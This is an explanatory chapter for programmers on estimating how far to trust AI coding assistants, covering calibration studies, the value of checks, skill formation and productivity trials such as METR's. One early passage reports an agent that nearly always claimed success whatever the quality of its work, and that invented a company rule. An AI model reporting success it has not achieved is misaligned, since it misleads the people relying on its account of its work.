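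Asking a reviewer to look for bugs seems to help. In one task, an agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, and it added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working because the change looked consistent with the other fields. The reviewer told to find problems traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. With Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, though with so few tasks this could be luck. With GPT, it lowered them all by about the same amount.

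Before the attempts, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so agreement between the models was misleading. Newer models may estimate their chances better, but programmers can't assume that they do. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, but in that study the confidence figures were still useful for ranking attempts.

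*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests why agents are so confident in their work. An agent working on tasks in a company's business software almost always reported success, whatever the quality of its work. It fixed misspelt field names because they raised errors immediately, but no error alerted it when it broke company policy. In one case the agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge, and the code based on that rule ran without errors. Training may add to the problem, since an agent that learns mostly from tests and error messages learns to treat a task as done once the code runs.

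### Why one right answer is weak evidence

Many programmers judge an assistant by giving it a task and checking whether it gets it right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a success can be trusted. The exam has 136 groups of four simple questions. The questions in each group need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

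The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a group four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but would get all 16 right an average of 86% of the time.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
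| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

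Asking the same question again exposes only some errors, because on many questions the model will repeat its mistake. Changing the details may expose more. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a group of four questions, it usually got only one of them wrong. A programmer who has a date parser from an assistant learns more by asking for one that handles a different format, and comparing the two, than by asking for the first one again.

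The exam's percentages don't apply to programming. It has no coding questions, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The nine best models got 83% to 97% of the text-only groups entirely right. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already failed. But small error rates compound in the same way in any long task. An agent that makes 20 independent decisions, each with a 98% chance of being right, gets all 20 right only 67% of the time.

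### How people adjust their trust

People might still learn from experience which assistants to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, one at a time, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for.

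For the first four questions, some participants had an assistant that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. On the fifth and last question, the assistant disagreed with every participant. If people learn from experience, the assistant with the good record should have been more persuasive. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer.

| Last question | Told the right answer after each discussion? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
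|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had got right with confidence | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had got right with confidence | No | 38% | 48% |

Experience made a difference only when participants found out who had been right. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had never been wrong (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Participants' trust started high, and only evidence of mistakes lowered it.

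Participants' prior knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that someone 90% confident in their first answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. For someone 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Users are therefore most likely to be persuaded by an assistant's mistakes on the subjects they know least about, which are often the ones they ask about.

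The experiments exaggerate some things, because the researchers told the assistant to persuade people, while a commercial assistant that gives a wrong answer isn't deliberately defending it. Most of the participants were psychology students, and conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute. Programmers also have the advantage of immediate feedback from running the code, but only on the mistakes that running it reveals. If a programmer never learns that a query returned the wrong rows, her trust in the assistant won't fall.

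Security flaws are the clearest case of errors that are easy to miss, because insecure code usually runs without errors. In an early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), participants who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those who worked alone, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That version of Codex is no longer in use, so the study is no guide to how secure generated code is today. The finding about misplaced confidence is more likely to still apply, because people still get no error message when they introduce a security flaw.

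People say they adjust their trust to the situation. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) collected written answers about ChatGPT from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, who were general users rather than programmers. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always check the output, 51% check it selectively and 11% never do. Many checked more when a mistake would matter, for example at work or in a university essay. About half said hallucinations had not changed their trust.

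These answers describe what people believe they do, and some people who claimed to check everything also admitted that they relied uncritically on the assistant's summaries. Ryser and colleagues recommend relying on intuition when checking isn't possible, although they acknowledge that it can mislead. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this is poor advice for unfamiliar subjects, where people could hardly tell a true argument from a false one.

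In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 76 people, most of them recruited in university classes, as they worked on a 25-minute task in Python or Java. They later interviewed 14 of them. The researchers call the typical approach "trust but verify". One participant looked up a link from ChatGPT on Google before using it, though the link was correct, and others treated generated code as a draft to test and adjust.

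But much of this verification was shallow. Participants often pasted in generated code, ran it, and moved on if it worked, without trying to understand it. The time limit encouraged this, and some said they felt guilty about it. A few didn't suspect the assistant even when something went wrong. One said "ChatGPT is always right" and blamed their own prompt, and another spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken. People who explain away an assistant's mistakes in this way don't learn from the feedback.

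### How much a passed check is worth

Running the code once and reading it closely are both checks, but they don't justify the same confidence. The difference depends on how many wrong answers get through. The formula for hard problems assumed a check that accepts every right answer, but many checks reject some. If p is again the share of answers that are right before the check, a the share of right answers that pass it, and b the share of wrong answers that pass it, then by Bayes' rule the chance that an answer is right once it has passed is

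p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and a check passes 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 665 right answers and 60 wrong ones pass, so 92% of the 725 answers that pass are right. If the check passes 80% of the wrong answers instead, 240 of them pass, and only 73% of the answers that pass are right. The table covers a wider range of pass rates for wrong answers, with the other numbers unchanged.

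| Wrong answers that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

A check like the one in the bottom row passes right and wrong answers equally often, so a pass gives the programmer no more reason to trust the answer. Judging an answer by how well it reads is almost as uninformative. Automatic checks can be surprisingly weak too. Wang and colleagues found that a GPT-5.4 program with a clean type check was only slightly more likely to pass its tests.

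The same calculation shows how far to trust an assistant's review of its own work. If an estimated chance of success of 70% or more counts as a pass, ordinary reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment passed 72% of the patches that didn't work, and reviews that looked for bugs passed 45%. On average, 28% of the patches worked. Even if the reviewers had passed every working patch, a pass would have raised the chance that a patch worked from 28% to only 35% with an ordinary review, or 46% with a search for bugs.

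If a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, each pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 95/20, or 4.75. Odds of 7 to 3 become about 11 to 1 after one such check and 53 to 1, or 98%, after two. But the second pass counts this much only if the two checks err independently. If an assistant misreads a requirement and then writes two sets of tests from the same misreading, passing the second set adds almost no evidence that the answer is right. Comparing the output with a figure that the customer supplied would add much more.

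### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and whether it pays depends mainly on what an undetected mistake would cost. Let p again be the chance that the answer is right. Let d be the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, c the cost of the check, and L the extra cost of finding the error later instead of now. Without the check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With it, the programmer pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the expected loss is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

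(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be right and a 15-minute check would catch 80% of errors. If an error would waste five hours, the check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 minutes, so it is worth doing. If an error would waste one hour, the check saves less than five minutes on average and isn't worth doing. The table shows how much time an error must waste before a check that catches 80% of errors saves more time than it takes.

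| Chance that the answer is right | One-minute check | 15-minute check | Two-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 3 hours | 25 hours |
| 99% | 2 hours | 31 hours | 250 hours |

A one-minute check, such as looking up a package on its registry page, is nearly always worth doing, even with a good assistant. A two-hour review makes sense for code that handles payments but rarely for a script that someone will run once and delete.

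Overconfidence in the assistant leads a programmer to skip checks that would have saved her time. Suppose an error would waste three hours and she thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time. A 15-minute check then seems to save only seven minutes on average, so she skips it. If the assistant is really right 80% of the time, the check would have saved an average of 29 minutes.

The rule leaves out the time a programmer loses when a check sometimes rejects a right answer and they look for a fault that isn't there. L should also include harm to other people, such as the colleague who gets called at night or the customer who pays the wrong price. Because the rule uses averages, it suits small, frequent mistakes but not a command that might delete the only copy of a database. The programmer should check such a command even if the average wouldn't justify it, or better, make a backup first so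 that the command can't destroy the only copy.

### Whether reliance weakens the ability to check

In the checking rule, d is the chance that the programmer catches an error, which depends partly on her skill. If d falls from 80% to 50% in the five-hour example, the check saves 15 minutes on average, which is as long as it takes. A programmer who gets worse at spotting errors therefore has less reason to check.

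In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using an assistant for a task that requires a new skill interferes with learning that skill. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Each engineer had up to 35 minutes to build two small features with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

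The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors in code, according to Anthropic's summary. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them without help.

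The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
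| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. The four who relied on the assistant for debugging may have scored lowest because they were already struggling. The table is a reason to try asking for explanations, but it doesn't prove that explanations improve learning.

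The trial is good evidence that people learn less about a new library when an assistant does the work, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial also can't show whether the gap lasts. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Participants who could get AI help cheaply improved by 1.32 points, compared with 1.95 for those with no AI help, but the evidence for a real difference was weak.

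It is sensible for programmers to delegate less to an assistant when they will need the skill often. A programmer who will maintain Trio code for years should write some of it by hand and try to diagnose the first few bugs before asking for help. Someone who needs the library for one afternoon loses little by delegating, if somebody else can check the result.

### Keeping a personal record

A programmer can estimate p for the formulas by tracking how often the assistant is wrong on her own questions. Published error rates are a poor source because they come from other people's questions and often from older models. Memory isn't reliable enough either, since programmers misjudge even how much time assistants save them. A spreadsheet is enough, with columns for the date, the model, the kind of task, her confidence before checking, the check she used, and whether the answer was right.

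An engineer has to write down her confidence in an answer before she checks it, because afterwards the answer will seem obvious. After some weeks she can compare her confidence with how often the answers were right. If she was 90% confident in each of 20 answers and only 14 were right, she has been trusting the assistant too much. This record gives her the feedback that changed people's behaviour in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

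The record should keep different kinds of task separate, because results for one kind may not hold for another. Spiess and colleagues' correction for single lines, for example, failed on whole functions. After three months, the record might look like this. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results.

| Kind of task | Answers checked | Right | Plausible true rate |
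|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Python | 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| Causes of bugs | 20 | 11 | 34% to 74% |
| Unfamiliar libraries | 12 | 5 | 19% to 68% |

Fifty answers leave a range of 67% to 89% for the true share of correct answers on everyday Python, which is wide enough to change decisions. At 67%, a 15-minute check that catches 80% of errors saves time on average if a mistake would lose you more than about an hour. At 89%, the mistake would have to lose you nearly three hours. The range narrows slowly with more answers, and 160 right out of 200 would still leave it at 74% to 85%. A perfect score can also mislead, since 20 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 84%.

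Which answers an engineer checks can distort her record of how often the assistant is right. If she checks only answers that look suspicious, the assistant will seem worse than it is. Counting unchecked answers as right will make it seem better. Checking every tenth low-risk answer, whether or not it looks suspicious, gives a fairer estimate.

Weak checks make an assistant look more accurate than it is. Suppose 70% of its answers are right, and an engineer's usual check passes 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. About 90% of all answers will pass, so if she records each pass as "right", her record will overstate the assistant's accuracy by about 20 points. She can correct some of this by updating old entries when bugs turn up later.

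New models arrive every few months, and each one makes the old results less relevant. An engineer can use those results as a starting estimate, but she should start a new count of results when the model changes and check answers more often until that count has grown.

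## Judging whether the assistant saves time

Even a correct answer from an assistant can take a programmer more time than it saves, because she has to write the prompt, wait, check the answer and make any repairs. A flawed answer can save time if repairing it is quicker than writing one from scratch.

### Adding up the minutes

Suppose the programmer who maintains the online shop needs to show the customer's phone number on the order page, in code she wrote herself. She also needs to connect the shop to a courier whose interface she has never used.

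| Minutes spent | Phone number | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | 4 | 10 |
| Waiting | 2 | 5 |
| Checking | 6 | 25 |
| Rework | 0 | 35 |
| **Total with the assistant** | **12** | **75** |
| **By hand** | **8** | **120** |

The assistant's code for the phone number is correct, but she loses four minutes by using it. Its code for the courier mishandles failed deliveries, and she has to repair it. She still saves 45 minutes, because on her own she would have spent most of two hours reading the courier's documentation.

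Some wrong answers aren't worth repairing, and she ends up doing the whole job by hand. Let k be the minutes she spends on prompting, waiting and checking, T the minutes the job takes by hand, and p the chance that the answer is right. Her average time with the assistant is then k + (1 − p) × T, which is less than T when

p > k / T

If an attempt takes 12 minutes, the assistant has to be right more than 80% of the time to pay off on a 15-minute job, but only 10% of the time on a two-hour job. On the eight-minute phone number job, no assistant is reliable enough. (The formula assumes that her check catches every error. Any that get through cost more later.)

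### METR's trial of early 2025

Programmers rarely time their work with an assistant, and their impressions of how much time it saves can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

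Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. If they could, they could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

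Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterward they believed it had. The table converts the percentages into minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 48 minutes |
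| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by economists | 37 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, and were wrong only about what AI would contribute.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. If a rejected suggestion is worth nothing, then by the formula above, an attempt with a 44% success rate saves time only if it takes less than 44% of the time needed to do the work by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings of tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about six minutes and three minutes of a 71-minute task.

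Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers overestimated the tools, so they kept using them where they would have been faster alone.
- They knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. They lost more time on kinds of task they had done before.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
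- The assistants were unreliable, as the low acceptance rate shows.
- The assistants lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line keeps old data working.

The trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, so the evidence for each explanation is only suggestive. Inexperience with the Cursor editor probably wasn't the main cause of the slowdown, because the developers who had used it before, fewer than half of the total, slowed down about as much as the others. Some developers also found working with AI less tiring, and may have knowingly given up some speed for ease.

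The trial's result doesn't carry over to unfamiliar code. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. The result is also out of date as a measure of the tools, because much stronger models have replaced the ones in the trial.

### The update of February 2026

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports the results of a second trial, which METR started in August 2025 with newer tools. The results cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom also took part in the first trial.

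| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 returning for the second | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new in the second | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, and those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed also said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

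A trial can miss a large gain if developers withhold some of their tasks from it. Suppose AI makes no difference to six of a developer's ten one-hour tasks but cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. AI would reduce the total from ten hours to seven, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the six, the trial will find no saving. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

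Other problems probably also hid gains. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working by hand. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

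Trials could also overstate how much AI has improved. Willison quotes a reply from the research team, which points out that heavy users of AI may become worse at programming without it. A trial would then measure a larger speedup even if the AI had not improved.

METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data is only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* goes further and says the data suggests "material acceleration". An improvement is plausible, since most of the known biases hide gains and the participants METR spoke to also thought there was one. But the estimate for returning developers comes from only ten people, and its interval still overlaps slightly with the first trial's.

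### Later estimates, and what "faster" means

METR doesn't appear to have published another developer trial by mid-November 2026. Its main later result is a survey, *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026), of 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers, conducted between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents were also asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

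METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

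Speed and value differ partly because people take on new tasks when those tasks become quicker to do. A programmer might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour when it would have taken her two days alone. She has worked many times faster, but if she would never have spent two days on the dashboard, it is probably worth less than two days of her time.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) argues that the gain in speed should be smallest on the tasks people did before AI and largest on the tasks they do now, with the gain in value somewhere between. Suppose a programmer used to spend four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes her coding four times as fast. She could now finish her old day's work in five hours, so she is 1.6 times as fast on that work. If she still codes for four hours a day, her new day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so by this measure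 she is 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are correct, but a manager who hears "2.5 times" may expect more than the team can deliver.

Estimates from chat logs have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR employees. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as rough upper limits, because the logs leave out work done without the agent and include work nobody would otherwise have done. The person with the highest figure kept more than two agents running at once on average.

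### Counting changes instead of hours

Companies usually count output rather than time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the main code.) Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

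Other changes at the company may have caused some of this rise. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the increase came as they used it more. But the company didn't assign AI at random, and busy developers also use more AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other methods gave smaller estimates that could be due to chance.

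The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers working on large, old projects they knew well gained nothing.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The average Claude Code bill also rose, from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

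Developers did not later revert (undo) a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the revert rate leaves out unnoticed bugs, bugs that engineers fix with a further change, and code that has become harder to maintain.

A pull request count also doesn't measure how much each change is worth. He and his colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. That rules out simple splitting, but longer code isn't necessarily more work. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take, and still took longer.

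Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports trials at three companies that gave randomly selected developers an early tool that suggests code as they type. Those developers completed 26% more tasks. But the trials counted pull requests, and Becker and colleagues point out that such a count can rise without any more work getting done.

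### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to examine whether the gains from AI carry through to finished software. It compares each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

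| Output | Level with AI, as a multiple of the level without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for that work. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that code can't replace any human effort. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

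output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. On this account, a team whose reviewers are already busy gains little from writing code still faster.

Release counts will show no gain for a project that publishes a new version every month, however much more each version contains. The data also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and provides little information about quality. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

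Estimating productivity from the amount of code produced requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

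Faster coding may also lead to more debugging. The best-known recent claim of this kind comes from an October 2026 survey, which found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of bugs. The finding fits the pressure on reviewers that He and colleagues measured, but it is weak evidence of how large debugging problems are, because Undo profits from them.

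### Measuring your own team

A team can learn more about its own case from a small trial than from any of these averages. The design below follows METR's but also measures reviewers' time and later repairs.

1. List the coming weeks' tasks and write down what "done" means for each. It should mean that a reviewer has accepted the change, since METR's patch reviews showed that passing the tests isn't enough.
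2. Record how long the developer expects each task to take, with AI and without.
3. Close the list, then flip a coin for each task to decide whether the developer may use AI. Nobody may withdraw or swap a task after the flip.
4. Record all the time that people spend on the task: prompting, checking, rework, the reviewer's reading, and any repairs over the next two months. Count waiting only if the developer did nothing else meanwhile.
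5. Before anyone sees the results, ask everyone how much time they think AI saved.

Suppose the results look like this.

| Average minutes per task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author, before review | 100 | 70 |
| Author, after review | 10 | 15 |
| Reviewer | 15 | 25 |
| Repairs in the next two months | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | **135** | **125** |

An author who remembers only the first row will say that AI saves 30%, but the team saves 7%.

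Chance can give one group harder tasks. This happened in METR's first trial, where the raw averages suggested a 34% slowdown before Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. A simple correction is to divide each task's total time by the developer's forecast for doing it without AI. If tasks with AI take 0.9 times their forecast on average, and tasks without it take 1.2 times, AI has cut the time by 25%. A team that compared only its AI tasks with their forecasts would see a 10% cut, because it wouldn't notice that its forecasts are too optimistic.

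Small trials can detect only large effects. The next table shows the results a team could easily get by chance if AI made no difference. It assumes that task times vary about as much as METR's first interval implies.

| Tasks in the trial | Results that chance could produce |
|---|---|
| 20 | 41% less time to 69% more |
| 40 | 31% less to 45% more |
| 100 | 21% less to 27% more |
| 200 | 15% less to 18% more |
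| 400 | 11% less to 12% more |

Most teams will need to run the trial for months or pool their results with other teams. Teams can also get more data by giving the same task to several engineers, but no engineer should do the same task twice, because according to *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, someone who has already seen a task will do it much faster.

If developers run several agents at once, it makes more sense to assign whole days or bundles of tasks than single tasks. The team can then record the total hours worked on each bundle without estimating how a developer's attention was split among agents. This leaves fewer units to compare, so the trial has to run longer.

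If a coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each task, the comparison should keep every task in its assigned group, even when a developer was allowed to use AI and didn't. Moving those tasks to the other group would let developers' choices affect the result, which the coin flip is meant to prevent. Keeping them in their assigned group measures the effect of *allowing* AI, and whether to allow it is usually what a team has to decide.

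Some biases will remain. Developers know when they are using AI, and someone who wants it to look good may work harder on the tasks done with it. Enthusiasts may leave their most promising tasks off the list, so the team should also record which tasks were left out, and why. Developers who have used AI every day for a year may be slow without it at first. What someone learns from the assistant on one task may speed up a later task done without AI, which would make AI look less useful. Code that its author doesn't fully understand may also take longer to change a year later, after the team has stopped counting repairs.
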